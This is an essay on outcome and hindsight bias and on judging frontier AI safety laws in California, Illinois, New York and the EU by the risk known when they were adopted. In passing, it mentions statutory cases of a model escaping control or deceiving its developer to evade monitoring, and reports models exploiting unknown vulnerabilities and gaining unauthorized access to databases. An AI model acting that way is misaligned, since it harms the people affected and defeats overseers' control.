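# Outcome bias and judging AI safety rules by the risk known when they were adopted

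## What outcome bias is and what AI safety rules are for

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision better or worse because of its result, when the result gives no new information about the decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologist Jonathan Baron and the decision scientist John Hershey told students about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have this operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man lives. A second version is identical except that the man dies. The students rated the physician's decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

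The physician knew the same facts and made the same choice in both versions. He was unlucky in the second, but that is no reason to think worse of him.

People are prone to the same mistake when they judge rules against rare disasters. Lawmakers in California, Illinois and the European Union have recently adopted rules meant to prevent very large harms from artificial intelligence, and voters, courts and later legislatures will judge those rules. A rule will tend to look unnecessary if no disaster follows and ineffective if one does. Either judgment can be wrong because, like the students' judgment of the physician, it relies on the outcome instead of the risk known when the decision was made.

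### Two biases

The alternative is to judge a decision ex ante, by the probability and size of the harm as people could reasonably estimate them when they made it. An ex post judgment also uses the result. The usual ex ante measure is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Without the operation, the man in the story can expect ten more years, so an 8% chance of dying in surgery is an expected harm of 0.8 years. The operation also offers a 92% chance of ending the pain and gaining five extra years, an expected gain of 4.6 years. (This assumes that a patient who survives the operation has a life expectancy of 70, which the story leaves a little vague.) Baron and Hershey chose the 8% after pilot work so that the decision would look difficult. It is not very difficult if only years count, though a patient who dreads dying next week may reasonably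 weigh the risk differently. With either weighting, the calculation gives the same result whether he lives or dies.

Hindsight bias is a separate error in which people believe, after an event has happened, that it was more probable or foreseeable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, in an experiment that Baron and Hershey describe. He gave people a scenario, told some of them how it had ended, and asked what probability others would have given that ending without knowing it. People who knew the ending guessed higher probabilities than the uninformed people actually gave.

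A hospital committee might review a patient's death during an operation that was estimated beforehand to carry an 8% risk of death. One member says a man in that condition clearly had a one-in-three chance of dying, and faults the physician for operating. She has hindsight bias, because knowing the outcome has raised her estimate of the risk. Her colleague accepts the 8% figure but still marks the physician down. He has outcome bias, because the death lowers his opinion of the decision without changing his estimate of the risk. A written record of the odds, made before the operation, would correct the first member but wouldn't help the second, because he never disputed the odds.

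Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling their subjects the probabilities. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018), in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, instead measured both how likely people thought an outcome had been and how they rated the decision. In one of their studies, 121 people read about a social worker who does not report the parents of a child with a broken arm and who turns out to have been right or wrong about them. The outcome changed ratings of the decision directly, rather than through readers' estimates of how likely abuse had been. This is one study on a conference poster, so it carries limited weight, but it fits the distinction between outcome bias and hindsight bias. Outside the laboratory, the two usually occur together. Hindsight bias is also awkward to point out to experienced people because, according to Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight Bias* (2012),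 they can confuse it with learning from experience.

### An old complaint

Arnauld and Nicole, philosophers and theologians associated with the Port-Royal Abbey, called it "a weakness and an injustice" to "judge decisions by events" in their 1662 textbook *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, better known as the Port-Royal Logic. They wrote that people hold a prudent man responsible for consequences that came about by chance or through someone else's malice. They compared such critics to astrologers, who always find the stars that produced an event once they know it has happened. Baron and Hershey open their paper with this passage and credit it to Arnauld alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* lists both men as authors.

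The last chapter of the same book contains an early statement of expected harm. The two men argued that fear of a harm should be proportional to its probability as well as its magnitude. They wrote that lightning kills at most one person in two million, so it is unreasonable to be terrified of dying in a thunderstorm. They also criticized a princess who heard that a falling ceiling had crushed some people and would never again enter a house without having it inspected first. She had considered the size of the harm but forgotten how rarely ceilings fall. Ian Hacking writes in *The Emergence of Probability* that these concluding pages contain what seems to be the first use of the word "probability" for something measurable.

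By the twentieth century, decision analysts, who use numbers to advise on choices under uncertainty, took the point for granted. Brown, Kahr and Peterson wrote in 1974 that nobody can infallibly grade decision makers by their results. In 1984 Ward Edwards described a decision as a bet, whose quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome", and called this "a very familiar elementary point". Baron and Hershey quote both, and set out to learn how familiar the point was to other people. They accepted that bad results often come from bad decisions, and thought that overextending this rule of thumb was mostly harmless. They worried about cases where a severe punishment or an election depends on the judgment.

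### Four cases

A safety rule is a bet in Edwards's sense. Here, it counts as sound if, on the evidence available the day it was adopted, the expected harm it could remove outweighed its drawbacks, and unsound otherwise. An unsound rule may do nothing about the danger, or it may reduce a real danger but have drawbacks far out of proportion to the benefit, as the princess's did. The table shows what happens when a judge looks only at whether a catastrophe followed the rule's adoption, approving of the rule if none did and condemning it if one did.

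| | No catastrophe follows | A catastrophe follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound rule** | A good bet that paid off. The judge approves, and is right. | A good bet that lost. The judge condemns it, and is wrong. |
| **Unsound rule** | A bad bet that happened to pay off. The judge approves, and is wrong. | A bad bet that lost. The judge condemns it, and is right. |

Someone who judges AI safety rules by their outcomes gets two kinds of cases wrong. She condemns a sound rule when a catastrophe follows it through bad luck, and she approves of an unsound rule when good luck prevents one. In the remaining cases she reaches the right answer for a poor reason.

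A preventive rule is harder to judge than the physician's decision in the bypass story, because nobody can see the baseline risk of a catastrophe, meaning the risk that would exist without the rule. The patient was visibly ill, so his recovery counts in the physician's favor. A decade without a catastrophe may mean that the rule worked, or that there was never much to prevent. A judge who leans toward the second reading will fault even a sound rule whatever happens, calling it needless if there is no catastrophe and useless if there is one.

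An observer who sees only that a decade passed without a catastrophe can hardly tell whether a safety rule reduced the risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a catastrophe costing $100 billion has a baseline risk of 2% over ten years, and that a rule costing $300 million halves the risk. The rule cuts expected harm from $2 billion to $1 billion, a benefit of over three times its cost. Yet the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 99% with this rule and 98% with an equally expensive rule that does nothing.

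### The rules now on the books

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Rules for such developers come in four main kinds.

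Some AI safety rules require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. California adopted the best-known of these rules, SB 53, in September 2025. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They say the law is partly meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, so a count of averted disasters would miss part of its purpose.

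The second kind of rule requires developers to report incidents. Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Illinois law is more specific about timing. A developer must notify the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

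Independent audits have made the least progress so far. From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor sees the unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Compliance does not show that the framework makes anyone safer. Illinois is the only one of the three states with a yearly audit requirement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

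Finally, a regulator may have the power to examine models itself. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, wrote that the European Commission would gain this power two weeks later, on August 2, 2026. It could then evaluate models, demand that a provider reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Providers had already been under the same obligations for a year, but no one could enforce them.

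The United States has no federal counterpart. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it to displace only the weaker state laws and to add audits for AI systems that help build new models. As of late November, the main attempts to override state AI laws had all come from the executive branch, and none was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

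### The harm in view

Illinois lawmakers define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. California's definition has the same casualty and damage thresholds, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the state code. Uuk summarizes the European rules without numerical thresholds, describing them as covering risks that scale to society, such as large cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats.

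"Foreseeable" refers to what could be known beforehand, which fits the purpose. The Illinois definition of a reportable incident applies that standard less consistently. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a thief takes the weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has nothing to report under that heading, although the security lapse is the same. One clause, however, requires a report even without injury when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

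Harm on the statutory scale does not appear to have occurred by the beginning of December 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become documented concerns. Their examples are models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. These intrusions are serious but fall far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The same group expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. Even the absence of statutory-scale harm is uncertain, because investigators may struggle to establish how much a model contributed to, say, a large cyberattack. On present evidence, all these rules belong in the "no catastrophe" column of the table, and the Illinois audits are still thirteen months away.

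## When a result is evidence about the decision behind it

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable, because the person judging can learn something from the result. A diner who knows nothing about a restaurant except that twelve people fell ill there last night is right to eat elsewhere.

Baron and Hershey accept this and sort what people know about a decision's possible results into three classes. Actor Information is what only the decision maker knew when he chose. Judge Information is what only the person evaluating him knows, which normally includes the result. Joint Information is what both know.

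A result can help the judge guess at Actor Information. Suppose a patient dies in surgery and his brother never learned what odds the surgeon knew. The death makes it somewhat more likely that the odds were poor and that she therefore should not have operated. The students in the bypass experiment did not need this inference because they already knew the odds. It is most useful when the judge has little other information, or when the decision maker has a motive to mislead him. For example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody made a bad decision.

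Results can also improve later decisions. In Baron and Hershey's card analogy, a person who draws from a deck of unknown composition learns something about its proportion of red cards, but he learns nothing if he knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back. This kind of learning requires a series of similar decisions, and it can't change how good the first one was.

A catastrophe would therefore be better evidence about an AI developer's conduct than about the legislature that regulated it. Hearings, expert reports and written objections are mostly public, so anyone judging the lawmakers can read much of what they knew, though not private discussions such as the bargaining over New York's audit requirement. A developer's internal tests and security lapses are much harder to see. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union apply to many of the same companies and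 models, so their outcomes are not independent. A single catastrophe could seem to discredit all four laws, even though it would be only one event.

### How much a result should count

*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, offers courts a test for weighing results. A result counts to the extent that it is more probable under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. For example, a juror might start with odds of 1 to 3 that a defendant is a murderer, then hear testimony that is six times as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The new odds are 6 to 3, or a two-in-three chance of guilt. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is irrelevant because it leaves the odds unchanged.

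The essay applies the rule to an imaginary world of 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Three-quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Someone who sees a bad result should raise the probability that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%. Judging decisions by their results is sensible in this world, although it is wrong a quarter of the time.

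Courts disagree about when to allow such reasoning. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. Most judges on the federal appeals court held that this was irrelevant because the jury must not know more than the officer knew when he fired. The dissenters replied that knowing the driver was unarmed could help the jury decide how he had moved and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters have the better argument on relevance. An unarmed man is less likely to move as though he were drawing a gun, and only the officer, who had an obvious interest in justifying the shooting, could report what he had seen. Jurors might still give too much weight to the fact that the driver was unarmed, which is a separate reason for keeping it from them.

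When the dispute is about someone's estimate of a risk, *Hindsight Evidence* requires two steps. The result must tend to show that the estimate was wrong, and the error must tend to show that the estimate was unreasonable. A critic of an AI law could easily complete the first step and fail at the second. If every competent forecaster in 2025 would have given the same low estimate, a catastrophe in 2027 is not evidence that lawmakers were unreasonable to rely on it.

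The weight a result deserves as evidence about a decision also depends on what other evidence there is. A witness's account of a car accident adds little if there is a video of it. For a safety rule, the closest equivalent to a video is a record of the evidence, estimates and objections that the rule-makers had when they adopted it. Someone judging the rule with a full record has less need to infer from the result whether the decision was sound.

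### Five years under a rule

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 1% a year without any rule. Supporters of a new rule believe it halves the risk, and critics believe it does nothing. For simplicity, assume each year's risk is independent of the last.

If the supporters are right, the probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.995<sup>5</sup>, or 0.975. If the critics are right, it is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 0.951. The likelihood ratio is 0.975/0.951, or about 1.03 in favor of the rule. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 0.025 if the supporters are right and 0.049 if the critics are, a ratio of about 2 against the rule. The table shows how much these ratios should change the opinions of people who start with different views.

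| Belief beforehand that the rule works | After five quiet years | After at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 33.6% |
| 80% | 80.4% | 66.9% |

Five quiet years should change almost nobody's mind. It would take about 457 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10 in the rule's favor. Even if the rule works, there is only a 10% chance of going that long without a catastrophe, so we would probably never get that evidence. A rule that removed the risk completely would reach the same ratio after about 230 quiet years.

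A catastrophe is much stronger evidence than a quiet period, but it is not decisive. Someone who was 80% confident that the rule works should still think it probably does after a catastrophe. Offsetting the catastrophe completely would take about 136 quiet years. This asymmetry is not a bias, because quiet periods are much more common. Before the five years begin, the large drop in confidence after a catastrophe and the small rise after a quiet period balance exactly when each is weighted by its probability. A judge who marks the rule down after a catastrophe but gives it no credit for quiet years, because each one is worth so little, will be too hard on it.

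How badly a catastrophe reflects on a rule depends on what the rule's supporters claimed. If they said it would cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.01% a year, a catastrophe within five years would be about 98 times more probable if the rule did nothing. Very few people should remain confident in the rule after that. Courts use the same logic in the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that occurred. Careful surgical teams almost never leave a sponge inside a patient, but the rate of heart attacks differs less between careful and careless surgery. A forgotten sponge that causes only discomfort can therefore be better evidence of malpractice than a fatal heart attack. Similarly, a catastrophe is weaker evidence against a rule that was only supposed to halve the risk, because it would be only about twice as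 probable if the rule did nothing.

People may also disagree about how much danger there was to begin with. Suppose a skeptic thinks the risk was only ever 0.01% a year, with or without a rule, while supporters think the rule halved a risk of 1% a year. Five quiet years have a probability of 0.9995 on his view and 0.975 on theirs. The quiet years therefore favor his view, but only by a ratio of about 1.025, which would move an undecided observer from 50% to 50.6%. A catastrophe would be about fifty times more probable on the supporters' view than on his. It would be strong evidence that the lawmakers were right to worry and much weaker evidence that their rule was useless, though angry voters may well remember only the evidence against the rule.

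These figures are hypothetical. Nobody knows the true yearly risk, and it probably isn't constant. Five quiet years with today's models would be even weaker evidence about the risk from much more capable ones. Different numbers would change the ratios, but whenever the catastrophe is rare and the remedy is partial, a few quiet years will fit all three accounts about equally well.

### Facts and value judgments

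A likelihood ratio cannot show whether a known risk was worth taking. *Hindsight Evidence* gives the example of a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. His chance of losing is 52.6%. Everyone knows the odds, so the result reveals nothing new, and his ex-wife's complaint that he was imprudent is just as valid if he wins.

In a second example, a fatal illness has two treatments. One costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving the patient, while the other costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whether the first is worth the extra $950,000 depends on the value of a ten-point increase in the chance of survival. Seeing one patient live or die could help someone decide only if they doubted the percentages.

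Arguments about AI rules mix the two kinds of question. Whether annual audits reduce the risk of a catastrophe is a question of fact, and events can provide evidence about it, though the evidence may be weak. Whether a given reduction justifies the cost to developers requires a value judgment. If a critic thought the cost too high in 2026, five years without a catastrophe provide no new argument on that point unless the critic has also learned something about the odds. The same applies to a supporter of the rules after a disaster.

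### Conduct that was wrong then and looks right now

Scientific evidence sometimes changes between when a decision is made and when it is judged. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that, on the evidence at the time, is too dangerous for that patient, and it harms him. By the time the case goes to court, new research has established that the drug is a reasonable choice for such patients.

Patients' lawyers rarely if ever bring such cases, perhaps because they assume that a treatment doctors now accept can't have been negligent. But there is a good argument that the doctor should pay damages. Given what anyone knew at the time, she took an unreasonable risk with someone else's health, and she didn't know that later research would support her. If courts excused her, other doctors would learn that they may ignore the evidence and hope new research supports them before the trial. The later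 research doesn't weaken the patient's claim for redress either, since he was harmed by a treatment that nobody had good grounds to give him at the time.

Courts much more often see the reverse case, in which a doctor follows accepted practice that later research discredits, and they generally don't hold her liable. Consistency requires judging the doctor in both cases by what was known on the day of treatment.

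The same goes for lawmakers. The intrusions by AI models since California passed SB 53 are a reason to keep or strengthen the law, but they don't show that it was sound in September 2025. If the danger turned out to be trivial, that would be a reason to repeal the law, but it wouldn't prove that adopting it was a mistake. A legislature deciding what to do next should use everything it has learned since, but voters should judge the people who passed the law by what was known at the time.

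### Penalties for results

Economists have another reason for attaching penalties to results, which is to influence what people do beforehand. Their standard model has a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent and can't see how hard he works. The result depends on luck as well as effort. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, works through a version in which the agent chooses between high and low effort. The principal wants high effort at the lowest cost, and the agent dislikes both effort and risk. If *s*(*x*) is the agent's pay after a result *x*, the best contract satisfies

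1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)/*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)]

Here *u*′(*s*(*x*)) is the value to the agent of one more dollar at that level of pay, and *f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) and *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities of the result under high and low effort. The positive numbers λ and μ reflect the constraints that the agent must be willing to take the job and must prefer working hard to slacking. Since an extra dollar means less to someone who already has more, the left side of the equation rises with pay. The agent's pay therefore depends again on a likelihood ratio, and he earns more after results that are relatively more probable under high effort.

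Suppose the agent in the formula is an AI developer, and high effort means taking precautions that halve a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. Over five years, the term in brackets is about 0.025 if there is no catastrophe and −0.98 if there is one. The best contract therefore gives the developer a tiny reward if no catastrophe occurs and a severe penalty if one does.

Holmström calls one feature of this result "quite surprising". The principal cuts the agent's pay after a bad result, as if she were inferring his effort from it, even though she already knows he worked hard. She knows because she designed the contract so that he would choose to, and he would not have done so without the threat of lower pay. So a penalty for a bad result need not imply that the decision was bad. A court could make a developer pay for a catastrophe while accepting that the developer had been careful and unlucky.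 Baron and Hershey also accept that there can be reasons to punish people more when the consequences are worse. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so severity is a clue to negligence. Even when a court does know, following the general practice may set a clearer precedent.

This argument applies only where effort is hidden. In Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), a principal who can observe the agent's action should base pay on the action itself, so that the agent no longer suffers for bad luck. If she can observe it only imperfectly, she should use whatever signals she has. An extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about the action beyond what the result provides. Economists call this the informativeness principle. It has influenced work on insurance and regulation, and many regard it as the most robust result in its field, according to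 *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*. Five years without an incident provide so little information about a developer's precautions that almost any direct observation of those precautions would add to it. This is a good economic argument for audits, and also an argument against punishing lawmakers for results, since their reasoning is largely open to inspection.

The same principle determines whether the size of a disaster matters. Holmström considers a homeowner who can make a burglary less likely but can't affect how much a burglar takes. The best insurance policy charges him a fixed deductible after any burglary and covers the rest of the loss, because the amount stolen is no further evidence about his precautions. *Hindsight Evidence* gives an example in which the size of the loss is informative. Three investment advisers each recommend something "safe", and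 their clients lose 2%, 40% and 99% of their money. Competent advisers often lose a little but hardly ever lose nearly everything. An AI rule might resemble either example. A requirement to guard a model's weights mainly affects whether a theft happens, so the death toll after a theft would add little evidence about the requirement. Rapid incident reporting is partly meant to limit the damage, so the size of a disaster would be evidence of whether it worked.

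Holmström also warns that strong financial incentives can backfire. At Wells Fargo, some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. An AI developer that had to pay a penalty for every incident it disclosed would have a similar reason to tamper with the count.

### When the injurer cannot pay

The law can control risk by making people pay for the harm they cause or by requiring precautions beforehand. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine which is better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether an injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue him, and what each system costs to run.

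Differences in knowledge often favor liability. A developer probably understands its own models better than a state agency does, and if it expected to pay for all the harm they caused, it would have reason to use that knowledge without being told to. But liability gives it less reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and halves a 1% yearly risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. It prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying, and a company that would have to pay the full $100 billion would buy it. A company with only $20 billion to lose would reduce its own expected payments by just $100 million a year, so it would save money by not taking the precaution.

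Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this problem. However, a company near bankruptcy may spend freely on safety, since the money would otherwise go to its victims. As Trout notes, this effect matters less for rarer accidents, so it gives little reassurance about catastrophes.

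Trout, of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, and that small startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they would have depended on investors for more money after a disaster. Those figures are now badly out of date. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion. The largest developers could probably pay for a disaster near the $1 billion threshold in the Illinois and California laws, but one a hundred times larger might still bankrupt some of them.

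A developer may also escape paying, whatever its assets, because victims don't sue or can't prove that its model caused the harm. But a regulator may require the wrong precautions. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, accounts for both problems and finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using them together is generally best.

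Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for some of its expected harm every year, before any disaster, instead of gambling on a judgment that it could never pay. Insurers could also charge careful developers less, if they can tell which ones are careful. According to Trout, the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes because ordinary policies exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure and limit the payout on any single claim. Human extinction, which some experts consider possible, is commercially uninsurable. Nobody would be left to collect, so the threat of paying afterward can't deter anyone, and only precautions taken beforehand can reduce the risk.

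## Experiments on how people, jurors and judges grade decisions

Psychologists can test for outcome bias by stating the odds in a story, changing only the ending, and comparing the ratings.

### Five experiments with stated odds

The bypass story comes from the first of five experiments by Baron and Hershey. They asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the decisions in 15 medical cases from −3 to 3. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs that differed only in the outcome, and on average the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. They rated the decision with the good outcome higher in 44% of the comparisons, the one with the bad outcome higher in 9%, and both equally in the rest. Many said they had repeated an earlier answer they remembered, so the gap would probably have been larger if each student had seen only one case from each pair.

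The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but outcomes had shifted the ratings of all four, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

One possible cause of outcome bias is attention, since a death in surgery may make the risk of death seem like a more important argument. To test this, Baron and Hershey had 41 students rate decisions from −30 to 30 and also rate the importance of the arguments on each side. Outcomes changed the importance ratings when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. They could not explain the difference, and attention accounts for at most part of the bias.

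The same experiment included a case about a precaution. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the probability to only about 17%, so the X-ray has a cost and a danger and can't justify treatment. In some versions the physician orders it anyway and it comes back negative. In others he skips it. These were the average ratings:

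| | She has no cancer | She has cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician orders the X-ray** | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| **Physician skips the X-ray** | −1.0 | −9.3 |

Both rows show outcome bias, but ratings differ more between the rows than within them. The students thought better of a pointless X-ray that missed a cancer than of a correct decision to skip it for a healthy patient. A later experiment with 29 students gave much the same result. This fits poorly with the prediction that people will call a precaution needless if nothing happens and useless if something does. The students approved of the precaution whatever the outcome and blamed the physician who did nothing. However, people are used to medical tests, and the patient who bears the burden of a test is the one who might benefit. People may not look as kindly on an AI law whose burden falls on developers.

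Baron and Hershey then tested decisions about money, where students had no reason to suspect that the decision maker had hidden medical knowledge. Forty students read about choices whose results depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. The students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

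People give more credit for caution when they can see the loss it avoided. Supporters of an AI safety rule can rarely get this credit, because nobody sees a catastrophe that the rule prevented.

The fourth experiment addressed the objections that students took a question about the "decision" to be about the result, or that they were judging the surgeon's skill. The students learned that the physician who made the decision never carried out the procedure, and they predicted his future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if advising new patients. The experimenters counted only the ratings of students who said outcomes should not affect their ratings. The bias was smaller than before but remained, at 2.9 points on the 60-point decision scale and 3.4 points on the competence scale. Some people who thought outcomes should count seemed to treat luck as a talent. One wrote that a good outcome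 "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

In half of the surgery cases in this experiment, the physician had two conflicting estimates, such as a 12% risk of death from one study and 4% from another. The conflict did not increase the outcome bias. This is mildly encouraging for AI policy, where estimates also conflict, though by much more than a factor of three.

The last experiment is the most persuasive because it set the outcome against the quality of the decision. It involved 111 students in a class on decision making that Baron taught, and each saw only one ending. Each imagined another student choosing between two decks on behalf of them both, with a red card winning each of them $20. The ordinary deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the mystery deck. In two of the four versions, the other student draws from the mystery deck first, puts the card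 back, and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is a mistake if his first card was red, because the mystery deck now looks better than even, but it is right if the card was black, so the student who loses both draws has decided better than the one who wins both.

The class nevertheless preferred the winner. Of the 29 students who read about him, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The rest did not change their minds. Few students cited the outcome as a reason, and some whose answers followed it said it did not matter.

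### A larger replication

Experiments on a few dozen students at one university can easily mislead. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass experiment with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each person read one version of the story, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and the patient either lived or died.

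The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 when the man lived and 0.45 when he died. The patient's own decision received 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Here *d* was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, which are large effects by the standards of psychology. The average ratings stayed above zero even after a death, so on the whole people didn't condemn the decision, though they thought less of it.

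Unlike participants in the original study, people in Aiyer and colleagues' replication generally said they should take the outcome into account. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still showed an outcome bias (*d* = 0.64), but the group is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

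Someone who believes outcomes should count, and counts them, is following her own standard. She may be wrong about what makes a decision good, but a reminder to ignore the outcome won't work on her because she doesn't accept that she should. However, the question was loosely worded, and participants asked about taking "the outcome" into account might have thought of the possible outcomes, which any decision maker should consider. They had also just rated the decision, and may have been defending their rating.

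Neither version of the experiment had a group that rated the decision without learning how it ended, so the results don't show whether the man's survival raised the ratings, his death lowered them, or both. A study would need such a group to test whether people rate a safety rule lower after a decade without incident than they would have at the start.

Outcome bias also appears outside questionnaires. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, who found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence that people's trust in financial agents depends on how the agents' risky investments turned out, even when the results were random.

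### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the one who failed. If they had judged the decisions by the risk involved, they would have been almost as critical of the manager with the near miss as of the one who failed.

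In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who were unaware of it. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

A lucky escape can justify lowering a risk estimate slightly. Suppose engineers think a fault has either a 1% or a 10% chance of destroying a spacecraft, and consider the two equally likely. Their overall estimate of the risk is 5.5%. If a spacecraft flies with the fault and returns safely, the estimate should fall to about 5.3%.

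Experience with real hazards doesn't seem to eliminate outcome bias. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes research in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for households deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, for Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and for deep-water oil drilling, among groups with different levels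 of expertise. An article on PreventionWeb gives the example of a homeowner whose house escapes a mudslide because of a chance arrangement of trees. She could conclude that the house is in a safe place or that she should move.

Visible damage leads people to interpret a near miss more cautiously. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told one group about a past hurricane near miss that had done no harm, a second group about one with obvious bad consequences, and a third group nothing about the past. The group that heard about the harmless near miss was the least likely to take protective action. Its members had the same general appetite for risk as the others but felt more optimistic.

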